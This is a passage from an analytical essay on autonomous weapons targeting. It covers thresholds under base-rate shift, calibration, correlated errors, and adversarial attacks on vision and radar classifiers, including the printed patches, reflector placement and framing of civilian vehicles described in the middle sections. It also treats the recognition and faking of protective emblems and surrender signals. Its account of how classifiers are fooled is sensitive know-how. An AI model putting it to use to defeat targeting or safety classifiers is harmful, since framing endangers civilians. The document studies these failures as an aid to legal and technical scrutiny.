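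p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] ÷ [b/(1 − b)]

The formula removes the old starting odds and puts in the new ones. If a detector's scores are correct where half the people are combatants, a fixed τ of 0.90 has these effects elsewhere:

| Share of combatants where the weapon is used | Probability that a person scored 0.90 is a combatant | Score needed for a true 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 |
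| 10% | 50% | 0.988 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.999 |

A man in the village who only just passes the threshold is therefore a civilian 11 times out of 12. Conversely, if the scores were correct for the village and the army moved the weapon to the front, a score of 0.50 would mean a probability of 99%, and the governor would hold fire on many lawful targets.

Elkan's proof assumes that only the base rate has changed and that each group looks the same as before. If the farmers in the new district carry rifles, more civilians will get high scores, and the formula will not correct for that.

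The correction also requires the new base rate. A medical study, *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), uses the same kind of correction and estimates its size from a pilot group of patients whose outcomes are already known. The equivalent for a weapon would be to establish which people in a local sample are combatants before deploying it. An intelligence estimate could replace the sample, but if it put the share of combatants at 10% when it was 1%, the corrected odds that a person is a combatant would be 11 times too high.

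*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image tasks and found that a rule for turning scores into decisions can perform poorly when the share of patients with the disease changes. It recommends estimating that share for each new site, recalibrating the scores and then choosing the decision rule again. For an autonomous weapon, this would mean resetting the threshold τ each time the weapon is moved to a new site.

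### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a correct attack gains B and a wrongful one costs C, both compared with holding fire, which counts as zero. If p is the probability that the target is lawful, the expected value of firing is pB − (1 − p)C. This is positive only when:

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful attack is 99 times as bad as a correct one is good, the probability threshold for attacking is 0.99. The weapon should therefore not attack a man who is 95% likely to be a combatant.

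Any choice of τ also implies that C is τ/(1 − τ) times B. A team that chooses 0.80 because it sounds strict has in effect decided that a wrongful attack is only four times as bad as a correct attack is good. Testing the classifier cannot determine C. Whoever sets τ also sets C relative to B, knowingly or not, whether that is a commander, the author of the rules of engagement or a manufacturer that ships the weapon with a default value.

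Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. A designer might count B as a gain for destroying a lawful target and also as a loss for letting one escape, which counts the same gain twice. With C = 99B, this mistake lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.98 and doubles the maximum allowed chance of a wrongful attack.

For protected objects, the same reasoning gives a very low threshold. If hitting a hospital does 99 times as much harm as a successful attack does good, the weapon should hold fire whenever the probability that a hospital is there exceeds 1%. Arkin's design can accommodate this because it has a separate threshold, τ, for each class. If τ were 0.99 for every class, the weapon would ignore a building that was 98% likely to be a hospital.

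#### What a stricter threshold gives up

Raising τ spares civilians but lets more lawful targets escape. Wolf imagines a system that looks for a set of features typical of an armed group's members. Someone who shows all of them is 99% likely to be a member, but only half the members show them all, so requiring every feature misses the other half. If the commander requires only 90% of the features, the system finds more members but also flags more civilians. Wolf argues that the legal duty to take feasible precautions requires the commander to quantify and weigh both effects.

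His main example is Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza, according to *+972 Magazine*. It reportedly rated most residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and proposed everyone above a chosen rating as a target, subject to a brief human check. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf does not assume it is true. Base rates matter a great deal when software screens a whole population. The detector in the village example would flag 40,000 civilians among two million.

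#### The legal rule on doubt

Article 50's presumption of civilian status works in the same direction as a large C. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, and they decline to say how much doubt is too much. Armies state the standard in words. An American rules-of-engagement card for Iraq required "reasonable certainty", and US counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty".

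In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), Schmitt argues that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. The cost formula has the same effect, since a larger B lowers the threshold. But with no limit on B, it would allow attacks that the law seems to forbid. If B were four times C, the threshold would be 0.20, and the weapon could fire at someone who was probably a civilian. Schmitt and two other lawyers wrote in 2016 that the presumption of civilian status applies at least where most of the evidence points to a civilian, or where the officer is not "fairly confident" that the person is a lawful target. A governor that derived τ from costs would therefore need a minimum above one half, however valuable the target.

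### Calibration

All of this assumes that the scores match how often detections are correct, which engineers check by measuring calibration. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) sorts detections into 25 groups by score and, for each group, takes the difference between the average score and the share of detections that are correct. The detection calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose there are only two groups. In the first, 80 detections have an average score of 0.90 and 64 of them (80%) are correct. In the second, 20 detections have an average score of 0.60 and 12 of them (60%) are correct. The differences are 10 points and 0 points, so the error is 8 points.

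Engineers can reduce the error after training by adjusting the scores to fit a set of labelled images. Beemelmanns and colleagues did this with a detector that finds cars, pedestrians and other objects in images from a vehicle's cameras. They then tested it on images corrupted to imitate conditions such as snow or excessive brightness.

| Camera detector | Calibration error on normal images | Calibration error on corrupted images |
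|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Best standard adjustment | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Their own adjustment | 3.0% | 7.2% |

The standard adjustment was still worth making, but it left more than twice the error once conditions changed. It applies the same correction everywhere, while the paper's method also considers how closely each detection resembles the correct detections from training. The paper's method helped more when the scores were adjusted on images from Boston and tested in Singapore, where its error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% for the best standard method.

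These figures are averages over detections with high and low scores. A governor with a τ of 0.99 acts only on the highest scores, whose error could be much larger than the average. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, add that the measured error depends on how researchers group the scores and is unreliable for small test sets, and military test sets are often small.

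Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that recent image classifiers tend to be underconfident on familiar images, being right more often than their scores imply. Corrupting the images raised confidence relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence, so calibration improved as the corruption got worse. Adjusting the scores on familiar images removed the underconfidence. Under the two most severe levels of corruption, every adjustment they tried left one of the networks, EVA, worse calibrated than no adjustment did. An army that calibrated such a network on its test range could make it overconfident in battle.

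The little evidence from military data gives cause for concern. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested calibration methods on the MSTAR radar images. Isotonic regression, the best standard method for the camera detector on normal images, improved calibration only slightly on MSTAR or made it worse. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described. An experimental target-recognition program did well under perfect conditions, but after a subtle change it was right only about 25% of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

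Poorly calibrated scores can still be useful if they rank targets in the right order. For such classifiers, Elkan advises finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. For a weapon, this means finding the score above which 99% of labels are correct. This requires many labelled trials under the conditions of use, and an army usually has few or none from a new battlefield.

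### Repeated looks and copied errors

When a camera labels the same man a combatant twice, the second label would confirm the first if the two looks were independent. Each label would then multiply the odds that he is a combatant by 47.5. In the village, the probability would be 32% after one label, 96% after two and 99.9% after three.

A detector that mislabels a civilian as a combatant in one video frame is likely to do so again in the next, because whatever caused the error, perhaps a long-handled tool on his shoulder, is still there. If it repeats the label nine times out of ten for a civilian and 99 times out of 100 for a combatant, the second label multiplies the odds that the man is a combatant by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A probability of 32% after the first label rises to 35% after the second. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second produces 300 labels, and software that treated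 them as independent would become almost certain that the man is a combatant when he is probably a civilian.

Moving to get a better look, as Arkin's robot can, or using a different kind of sensor can help if it removes the cause of the error, for instance by showing the blade of a hoe that was mistaken for a rifle. Neither helps if the man is a farmer who carries a rifle to protect himself. Both sensors would correctly detect the rifle, but their agreement would not make him any more likely to be a combatant.

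Classification errors can also be correlated across a fleet. Suppose 100 drones each meet a bus of a type that was missing from the training images, and each has a 2% chance of labelling it an enemy vehicle. If the errors were independent, the army could expect about two wrongful attacks and would almost never have more than ten. If all the drones run the same model and respond alike to that bus, there is a 98% chance of no wrongful attacks and a 2% chance of 100. The average is still two, but a commander who saw the first few drones do well before any of them met such a bus would learn little about the risk of all 100 attacking. Having a second drone confirm the label would also add almost no protection.

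Soldiers can share errors too, for example when a whole unit receives the same false intelligence, but they are less likely to all misread a shape the same way. With copied models, however, once someone discovers an error, engineers can fix it in every drone with one update.

Engineers can also combine several separately trained networks. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight image-classification tasks and found that averaging the outputs of several was among the most effective ways to keep scores calibrated when conditions changed. But when Beemelmanns and colleagues combined six detectors, the calibration error was slightly higher than for a single one (9.1% against 8.6%), partly because their software wrongly merged neighbouring objects in crowded scenes. Separate training also does little about gaps in the data, so if none of the networks has trained on that type of bus,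 they may all get it wrong.

### What a written threshold adds

Defenders of thresholds can reply that soldiers also fire on uncertain identifications, and nobody knows at what probability. Schmitt writes that well-trained attackers weigh the target's value, their doubts and the danger to civilians largely by intuition. Two soldiers with the same order to be reasonably certain may apply different standards, and neither may be able to say what his own is. A τ of 0.99 is written down before the mission, so a lawyer can object to it, a commander can raise it for an attack in a town, and an investigator can check afterwards whether the weapon followed it. This is an advantage, especially since τ also shows how the army weighed a wrongful attack against a successful one.

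Schmitt and Schauss object to treating certainty as a single threshold, because how much doubt is reasonable depends on the circumstances. They use formulas to show how the considerations interact, but warn against using them to make targeting decisions mechanically. Designers could meet part of this objection by letting the threshold τ vary with the target and the place.

A more serious weakness is that τ records only the standard the army intended. If the Air Force program's scores had averaged 0.90 during the failed test, a τ of 0.80 would have let most of its labels through, although about three in four were wrong. To know what standard a weapon meets, an army would have to measure how often the weapon's labels are correct where it operates, and measure again whenever the population or conditions change.

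## Camouflage, decoys and adversarial inputs

An army can measure how often its weapon's labels are correct in a particular place, but an enemy who knows about the weapon can then change what the weapon's sensors record there. Many ways of doing this are old and lawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I lists camouflage and decoys among the ruses of war it permits. Learned classifiers add a new possibility, because an enemy with a copy of the network can calculate which changes will alter its labels.

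### Hiding, decoys and framing

An enemy can hide a real target, build a decoy (a worthless object that looks like a target), or make a protected object look like a target.

When a tank is hidden, the controller proposes no attack, so the governor has nothing to check. The target escapes but no civilians are in danger, as when the system fails to identify a convoy.

When a plywood decoy is labelled "rocket launcher", the governor finds that an obligation applies and no prohibition does, so it allows the attack. The attacker wastes a weapon, and people living nearby may be harmed. If commanders have given rocket launchers a military necessity of 5, the governor will accept high collateral damage to destroy the decoy.

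Framing causes the harm that the governor exists to prevent. If somebody gets the classifier to label a civilian bus as an enemy vehicle, the governor treats attacking the bus as required, just as it does when the classifier makes that mistake by accident. But an enemy can cause the error deliberately as often as it likes. An armed group that wanted to discredit an army, or make it give up the weapon, would have a motive for framing.

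The rule check cannot detect any of these deceptions from the label. It can stop the attack only if another assertion, from a source the enemy has not altered, triggers a prohibition. For example, if the enemy makes a bus outside the kill zone look like a military target, the governor still blocks the attack because it also checks the target's position. An enemy can also make a fighter look protected, for instance with a false red cross or white flag, but the law treats that very differently.

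### Why small changes can alter a label

A neural network calculates a score for each class from the numbers that make up an image. Anyone who has the network can work out how much a slight change to any one of those numbers would change a score. Most of these effects are almost zero, but an attacker can change every number by the same tiny amount, raising or lowering each one so that all the effects move the score in the same direction.

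Suppose an image consists of 300,000 numbers and the attacker changes each by 0.4% of its full range, which a person would hardly notice. Suppose also that changing one number across its full range would shift the score by 0.01 on average. These are the total shifts:

- Chosen directions: 300,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 = 12
- Random directions: √300,000 × 0.004 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02

If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, a shift of 12 turns odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of "truck" into about 160 to 1 against. Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. Real networks do not add up effects this neatly, but the example shows how a network can classify ordinary and even noisy images accurately and still fail on a deliberately altered one. Engineers call such an image, or an object that produces one, an adversarial input.

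Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, recount its later use in the physical world, where Kevin Eykholt and colleagues attacked road-sign recognition with printed markings in 2018 and Simen Thys and colleagues printed a patch that hid people from a person detector in 2019.

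### What an enemy needs

A digital attack changes the image after the camera has recorded it, so the enemy needs access to the weapon's data. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intruder with that much access could probably do something more destructive.

A physical attack changes the scene, for example with a printed patch on a vehicle's roof. The enemy doesn't need access to the weapon, but the pattern has to work after printing and despite changes in sunlight, distance and angle. Shrestha and colleagues list three limits: printers can produce only some colours, a roof has limited flat space, and a camera high above averages away fine detail. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre patch is about 36 pixels wide.

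The enemy also needs to know something about the network. With a full copy, he can calculate the pattern directly (a white-box attack). Without one, he can train a substitute and hope that a pattern that fools it will also fool the weapon (a black-box attack). Investigators reportedly found unencrypted software in a Russian drone, so an army that loses drones over enemy territory should probably assume that the enemy has a copy of its network.

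### Patches against aerial detectors

Adversarial patches work very well when researchers paste them into images. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) cut a car detector's average precision from 56 to 6 by adding a calculated pattern to the cars' roofs. A random pattern of the same size cut it to 20, so most of the drop came from simply covering the roof.

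The best outdoor result for the attacker comes from an older paper, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). Du, Chen and colleagues printed patches, fixed them to the roofs of three cars and filmed the cars from above. The detector's score for a car fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car and the light. The team had full knowledge of the detector and designed the patches using footage of the same street and car park. Woo and Lee's paper takes its outdoor figures from Du and colleagues, so it is not a second outdoor test, although Shrestha and colleagues cite it as independent evidence.

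Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, got the opposite result. Pasting a patch onto test images cut one detector's average precision from 71 to 2, while a random patch of the same size made no difference. They then printed patches four feet square, put them on and around a Jeep in the California desert and filmed it with a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). They found no frame in which a patch worked.

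They ruled out some simple explanations. A patch still worked when they pasted it into the desert footage, and printed patches still produced false detections in close-up phone photographs. In one pasted example, shrinking the patch by about a tenth removed its effect, so they suspect scale was the main problem. They had designed nearly all the patches without random changes of size, angle and brightness, which Du and colleagues had used to make their patches more robust, so some of the failure may reflect a weak attack.

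Hartnett and colleagues conclude that the danger "may be overstated", while Du and colleagues call physical attacks a realistic threat. Height probably explains much of the disagreement, since Du and colleagues filmed from roughly 40 to 60 metres. Shrestha and colleagues tested height directly in a simulator, with a roof patch limited to colours that their own printer could produce. Their main target was a segmentation network, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. Seen from almost directly above, these were the results:

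| Height | Share of vehicles the network lost because of the patch |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 40–50 m | 6.7% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

The patch never worked when the camera viewed the vehicle from more than 60° off the vertical. Against detectors that output bounding boxes, it succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than an ordinary decal of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues also printed the patch, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances scaled to match the simulated heights. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. With so few pairs, the true success rate could be as high as 13%, so the test cannot show that printing weakened the attack.

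In another experiment, they calculated a separate patch for each of 24 images, using only printable colours, and every attack succeeded. A single printable patch for all vehicles, heights and placements succeeded on 42% of the same images. A driver is therefore worse off than a hacker who can alter the image, because he has to paint his roof before the drone arrives and can't know exactly what the image will contain.

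Printing also weakened adversarial patches in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), where a detector's average confidence was 0.96 on clean images, 0.55 with the patches added digitally and 0.88 with the same patches printed.

#### Unfamiliar networks

Whether a pattern works on a network it was not designed for seems to depend on the attacker's goal. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that cut average precision by at least 47.1% on unfamiliar detectors, though the physical test used a projector instead of a painted vehicle. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a subtler attack on driving systems, which shifts a car's apparent position from frame to frame. It generally failed on other detectors, where the final shift was at most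 13 centimetres.

Framing a bus also requires the classifier to assign a specific wrong label, so it may transfer less well than hiding. The experiments described here mostly measure how often a vehicle or person goes undetected, so they do not test this.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) studies camouflage worn by people. It starts from splinter-style patterns in ordinary military colours and adjusts only the shapes. When computer-generated figures wore the adjusted patterns, a detector's average precision was 32 to 43 points lower than when they wore random shapes in the same colours. The patterns also worked against other detectors of the same family, but changing the colours removed most of the effect. Nobody has yet tested the patterns on real cloth, where dirt and fading might alter the colours.

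### Reflectors against radar

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates attacks on networks that identify the ten vehicles in the MSTAR radar images. The attacker places metal reflectors on and around a vehicle, which add bright points to the radar image. Unlike earlier simulations, it does not assume that the attacker knows where the radar will be.

Without reflectors, the main network identified 99.6% of its test images correctly. Four reflectors in calculated positions made it mislabel 69.1% of the vehicles it had previously identified. Four reflectors in random positions, still facing in four directions so that the radar would always pick one up, made it mislabel only 7.4%. The attack therefore depends on the reflectors' positions, not just on added clutter. Eight reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%, but required more work and made the vehicle more conspicuous.

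Positions calculated for this network worked even better on AlexNet (76.9%), but most of the other networks were poorer substitutes for the one under attack.

These figures come entirely from simulation, and Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated such an attack on a real radar. Their rate also counts every wrong label, including those that would not change the governor's decision, such as a T-62 tank classified as a T-72.

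### Plywood, stripes and cardboard boxes

Cheaper methods, such as decoys, have a better record in war. Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024) cites a Washington Post report that within weeks Russia fired at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, worth $6.5 million each, at wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher. Forces News interviewed a maker of inflatable tanks and launchers, most of which take minutes to set up. He adds a heat source so they also look real in infrared.

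In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russian forces had begun painting trucks with zebra stripes to confuse the recognition software of Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace expert at the University of Texas, said the stripes make a truck look unlike the images in the software's training set. A person would still recognize the truck easily, but engineers would need thousands of new images to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern. Photographs already show a truck with black and white swirls. How well the paint works is unclear. RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says it depends on the sensors, the algorithms and whether the drones also carry thermal cameras.

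A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strikes. This gives limited protection against camouflage stripes if the operator mainly checks objects that the software has flagged, because a truck hidden from the software may then be hidden from the operator too.

Stripes could also endanger civilians. The drones hunt trucks on roads that civilians share, and an army that loosens its classifier to catch disguised trucks will probably flag more civilian trucks.

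*Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre, describes a test in which US Marines evaded a robot trained to detect people. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* and Business Insider both retell the story. A DARPA team spent six days with a group of Marines, improving the robot's detection. Eight of the Marines then tried to reach the robot, in the middle of a traffic circle, and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked along holding fir branches. The Marines succeeded without a copy of the network, because they could reasonably guess that its training had included few examples of people behaving like this.

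### Defences and what they cost

In adversarial training, engineers attack their own network while training it and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Training takes several times as long, accuracy on ordinary images usually falls, and the protection is weaker against kinds of attack that the engineers left out.

Other defences look for the patch and remove it before the detector runs. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack. These are some of their results for patches that hide people, averaged over 11 detectors:

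| Defence | How it works | Average precision under attack | Lowest result | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 | | |
| SAC | Outlines the patch and removes it | 61 | 21 | 0.04 s |
| NAPGuard | Uses a second detector to find patches | 76 | 47 | 0.5 s |
| PAD | Finds and removes patches without knowing the attack | 76 | 41 | About 30 s |
| NutNet | Uses a generative network to find areas unlike ordinary images | 77 | 56 | 0.07 s |

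The best defences recover much of the lost performance, but some are far too slow. PAD takes 30 seconds to process one image, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover 600 metres. Many defences also fail against attacks designed to get around them. Zheng and colleagues improved existing defences by about 15 points on average by training them on their own collection of 94,000 attacked images, which suggests the defences had been trained on too narrow a range of patches.

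Certified defences come with a proof that patches within an assumed size and number cannot cause a given failure, such as hiding an object. The proof does not cover a truck striped all over, or a decoy such as a plywood rocket launcher, which deceives without a patch.

Adding a second kind of sensor forces the enemy to deceive both, as the makers of heated decoys already try to do. The drawback depends on how the weapon combines the results. If it fires only when its camera and thermal sensor agree, and each independently detects 90% of real targets, it detects only 81% of them, and an enemy can escape by hiding from either sensor. This is still a good tradeoff for a weapon that must spare civilians, because requiring agreement makes decoys and framing harder.

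### Decoys also fool people

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that people fall for decoys too. The NZ Herald reports that Russian drone operators attack fake launchers, howitzers and tanks made of wood, cardboard and scrap metal. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes Ukrainian crews who stay near dummy Patriot batteries, move them around and tend them after a strike so that the Russians believe they hit something real. According to the institute, such techniques have helped Ukraine's Patriot units survive for more than three years.

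The laboratory results also partly support the defenders. Patches tend to be less effective when they are printed, or seen from a height or at an angle. Zheng and colleagues found that they also weaken with distance, with the detector's average precision against printed patches rising from 60 to 85 as the camera moved back to nine metres. Hartnett and colleagues add that a patch would interest an enemy only if it worked better than the cheap decoys and camouflage the enemy already has, which for now it probably does not.

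But people and classifiers make different mistakes. A sentry would have noticed the giggling from the box, and a person who has fallen for one striped truck will recognise the next. Every drone running the same classifier will miss the same trucks until engineers retrain it. When a few decoys waste missiles, that is a military problem, and an army can decide for itself whether the weapon is still worth using.

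Framing is different because it harms civilians, and it may not require any mathematics. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that forest-green paint and the letter "Z" are obvious cues for software that targets Russian vehicles. A civilian truck can have both. A human operator might also mistake it for a military truck, but could change his mind on seeing it unload bread outside a shop, whereas a governor would need a rule that took such evidence into account.

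## Protective emblems and surrender signals

An army may paint zebra stripes on a truck to confuse a classifier, but it may not disguise the truck with a red cross. The red cross is a protective emblem, which marks people and objects the law protects, and Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids its misuse. Article 37 forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by inviting him to trust in the law's protection and then betraying that trust. For example, a soldier commits perfidy if he raises his hands in surrender and then shoots the men who come to take him prisoner.

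A governor should block an attack when it detects a protective emblem or surrender signal. Arkin's algorithm does this when the target has surrendered, and a similar prohibition could cover people and objects marked with the red cross. If the system misses a genuine sign, the attack goes ahead, but if it accepts a false one, it spares an enemy who may go on to kill.

### The signs

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker et al., 2026) lists three more signs: the Blue Shield for cultural property, the civil defence sign, and a sign for sites, such as dams, that contain dangerous forces.

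An emblem signals protection but does not create it, so an unmarked hospital is still protected. Fainchtein and colleagues note that most humanitarian medical organisations use their own logos. Soldiers must respect these logos too if they can reasonably understand their meaning. A classifier trained only on the official emblems would miss them.

Surrender has no single sign. Soldiers can raise their hands, hoist a white flag or call out. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, aircraft can waggle their wings and ships can lower their flags.

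### What sensors pick up

Red Cross staff tested emblems from the air during Italy's war in Ethiopia in the 1930s. *Hiding the emblem* reports that a nine-metre flag on the ground was easy to make out from 2,200 metres, but a 60-centimetre emblem on a lorry and a one-metre emblem on an aircraft's wing could not be seen. Modern cameras are better, but the emblem's size still affects detection. At 5.6 centimetres per pixel, the lorry's emblem would be about 11 pixels wide, and the detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested did worst on objects under 32 pixels.

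An ordinary red cross is invisible to a thermal camera because its red and white parts are at the same temperature. *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) describes the ICRC's tests of adhesive tape that reflects heat differently from the background. In March 1995, a helicopter flew over a lifeboat carrying taped crosses of 1.3 square metres. The crew had difficulty identifying them in continuous rain and thick cloud, and results improved only slightly when the cloud lifted. That November, the ICRC put four flags, from two to ten metres across, on a roof, and an aircraft filmed them by day and night. The crosses were visible, though dew dimmed them in one night photograph. Loye concluded that medical units needed the tape wherever armies used thermal cameras.

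The tape helps a person looking at a thermal image, but it may do nothing for a weapon that is not designed to detect crosses. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler et al., 2024) describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that finds its own targets. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match those of a target. Armies use some armoured vehicles, such as the M113, both for combat and as ambulances. A painted cross would change none of the three properties, so the shell could attack an M113 ambulance with an intact emblem.

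People also miss protective emblems. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, discuss the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and the Saudi-led coalition's attacks on hospitals in Yemen. They write that these hospitals had reported their locations, were on the attackers' no-strike lists and displayed a red crescent. Most of the attacks in Yemen were on targets that came up at short notice, leaving the attackers little time to consult a list. Software could check a list in milliseconds, an advantage over a hurried crew if the list is correct.

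### Recognising surrender

Few published measurements exist of how well machines recognise protective emblems or surrender signals. Devitt and colleagues illustrate a standard detector picking out red crosses on hospital tents and trucks, but give no error rates. The evidence on surrender is mostly expert judgement, and the experts disagree.

Wood thinks machines can already recognise surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) accepts that a robot may be able to identify an enemy soldier, perhaps by finding a body-sized heat source within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. He thinks surrender is much harder to recognise because the robot has to tell what the soldier is doing, such as dropping his weapon, leaving cover or putting his hands up. A man who has just put his rifle down at his feet would still match the heat and radar profile.

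Wood and Sparrow also disagree about who is responsible for making a surrender signal clear. Wood places that responsibility on the person surrendering, as Article 41 does. Sparrow replies in effect that clarity depends on shared conventions, which vary between countries and between kinds of unit. A soldier facing a drone cannot know which gestures its classifier was trained on. The army that owns the drone could publish a list of those gestures, as it might drop leaflets today. This seems the best answer to Sparrow's point, though the list would also show soldiers how to fake a surrender.

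### Why reliable obedience rewards cheating

A false sign is worth more to a fighter the more dependably his enemy honours it. If h is the probability that a weapon honours the sign, V is what the fighter gains by being spared and c is the cost of faking, including the risk of punishment, then faking pays when:

h × V > c

Better recognition of protective emblems can increase the incentive to misuse them. Suppose 20 genuine ambulances work along a stretch of front. If drones recognize a red cross one time in ten, painting one on an ammunition truck is hardly worth the trouble. If engineers raise that rate to 99 in 100, the expected gain is about ten times as large for the same cost of paint. If 60 truck crews then paint crosses on their trucks, only a quarter of the crosses on the road are genuine.

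With a threshold of 1% for protected objects, the drones should still spare every vehicle marked with the cross until almost 2,000 of the crosses are false. An army losing a battle to the falsely marked trucks probably won't wait that long. If it orders its drones to ignore the cross, the 20 real ambulances will lose their protection.

Surrender has the same problem, and Sparrow adds that a drone usually cannot take prisoners, so soldiers could surrender to it, wait for it to leave and lose nothing. If no unit comes to capture them, he thinks they would even have the right to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. But if their enemies expect this, they may treat every surrender to a machine as a trick. Arkin's governor alerts friendly forces to collect the prisoner, which helps only if some are nearby.

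Sparrow thinks a weapon could plausibly recognise perfidy when a unit signals surrender and immediately opens fire. It would be harder to classify a second surrender signal from the same unit, because that one may be sincere. A drone that transmits video would give prosecutors evidence of the first, false surrender, unless the enemy jams the link and destroys the drone.

A soldier who wrongly trusts a white flag may die, but if a drone wrongly accepts one, its owner loses only the drone, unless the spared fighter later kills someone. An army can therefore have its machines accept more doubtful surrenders than it would ask its infantry to accept.

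### AI that can only withhold fire

Jason Scholz, Jai Galliott and colleagues propose weapons whose AI would only recognise protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender, and avert attacks on them. Galliott calls this "minimally-just autonomy" in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. He argues that fears about speculative future AI have kept armies from making their current weapons comply better with the law.

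Someone or something else chooses the target, such as a pilot or the coordinates in a guided missile. The AI can only cancel the attack. This asks much less of perception than Arkin's governor does:

| | Arkin's governor | Protective AI |
|---|---|---|
| Does it have to establish that the target is lawful? | Yes | No |
| Does it have to recognise protected signs and sites? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have to estimate harm to bystanders? | Yes | No |
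| What happens if it recognises nothing? | The weapon holds fire | The attack goes ahead |

A mediocre detector can still be useful for cancelling attacks that people have mistakenly aimed at protected targets. Suppose people order 1,000 attacks, 10 of them mistakenly aimed at hospitals or ambulances, and the weapon's sensors can pick up a protective sign on 6 of those 10 targets. An AI that recognises 80% of such signs would cancel about 5 of the 10 mistaken attacks. If it also gave false alarms in 1% of the other attacks, it would cancel about 10 lawful ones, most of which the army could order again. When the AI misses a sign, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the AI.

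Fog or a broken camera makes Arkin's governor safer but protective AI useless, as the bottom row of the table shows. Protective AI therefore suits a weapon whose target a person has already checked, but it offers little reassurance about a weapon that finds its own targets.

Relying on emblems would also leave most victims unprotected, because civilians don't wear them. A cleaner with a broom, for example, has no emblem for the AI to recognise. Devitt and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. In most of them, attackers had missed signs that civilians were present or had mistaken them for combatants. Scholz, who co-wrote Devitt's paper, and his colleagues want AI to identify protected people more generally, which would cover many more of these cases. But the AI would then have to classify people as civilians, with all the difficulties that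 brings, although its mistakes would at least tend towards holding fire.

A further objection is that commanders who trust the AI to catch their mistakes may check targets less carefully, and the weapon could then do more harm than it would without the AI. Another is that some attacks on hospitals are deliberate. Devitt and colleagues cite New York Times evidence of such attacks by Russia and Syria. An army that intends such an attack could switch the AI off or use its detector to find hospitals.

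The incentive to fake signs remains too, and Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that spoofing could undermine such systems.

### Emblems that answer back

Painted emblems are cheap to copy, so one way to discourage fakes is to use a sign that is harder to copy. Hinck and colleagues propose such a sign for hospitals and other fixed sites. The site continuously broadcasts a radar signal containing its position and a secret code. An approaching weapon uses satellite navigation to work out where it is relative to the site, then checks a database to confirm that the code is authentic and belongs to the broadcast position. If it does, the weapon sends a radio query to a tag on the building, much as aircraft identify friends by radio. Once the tag replies, the weapon must abandon the attack.

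The position check would detect a tank that copied a hospital's code and drove elsewhere. It would not detect a tank parked beside the hospital, though sparing that tank may be right anyway.

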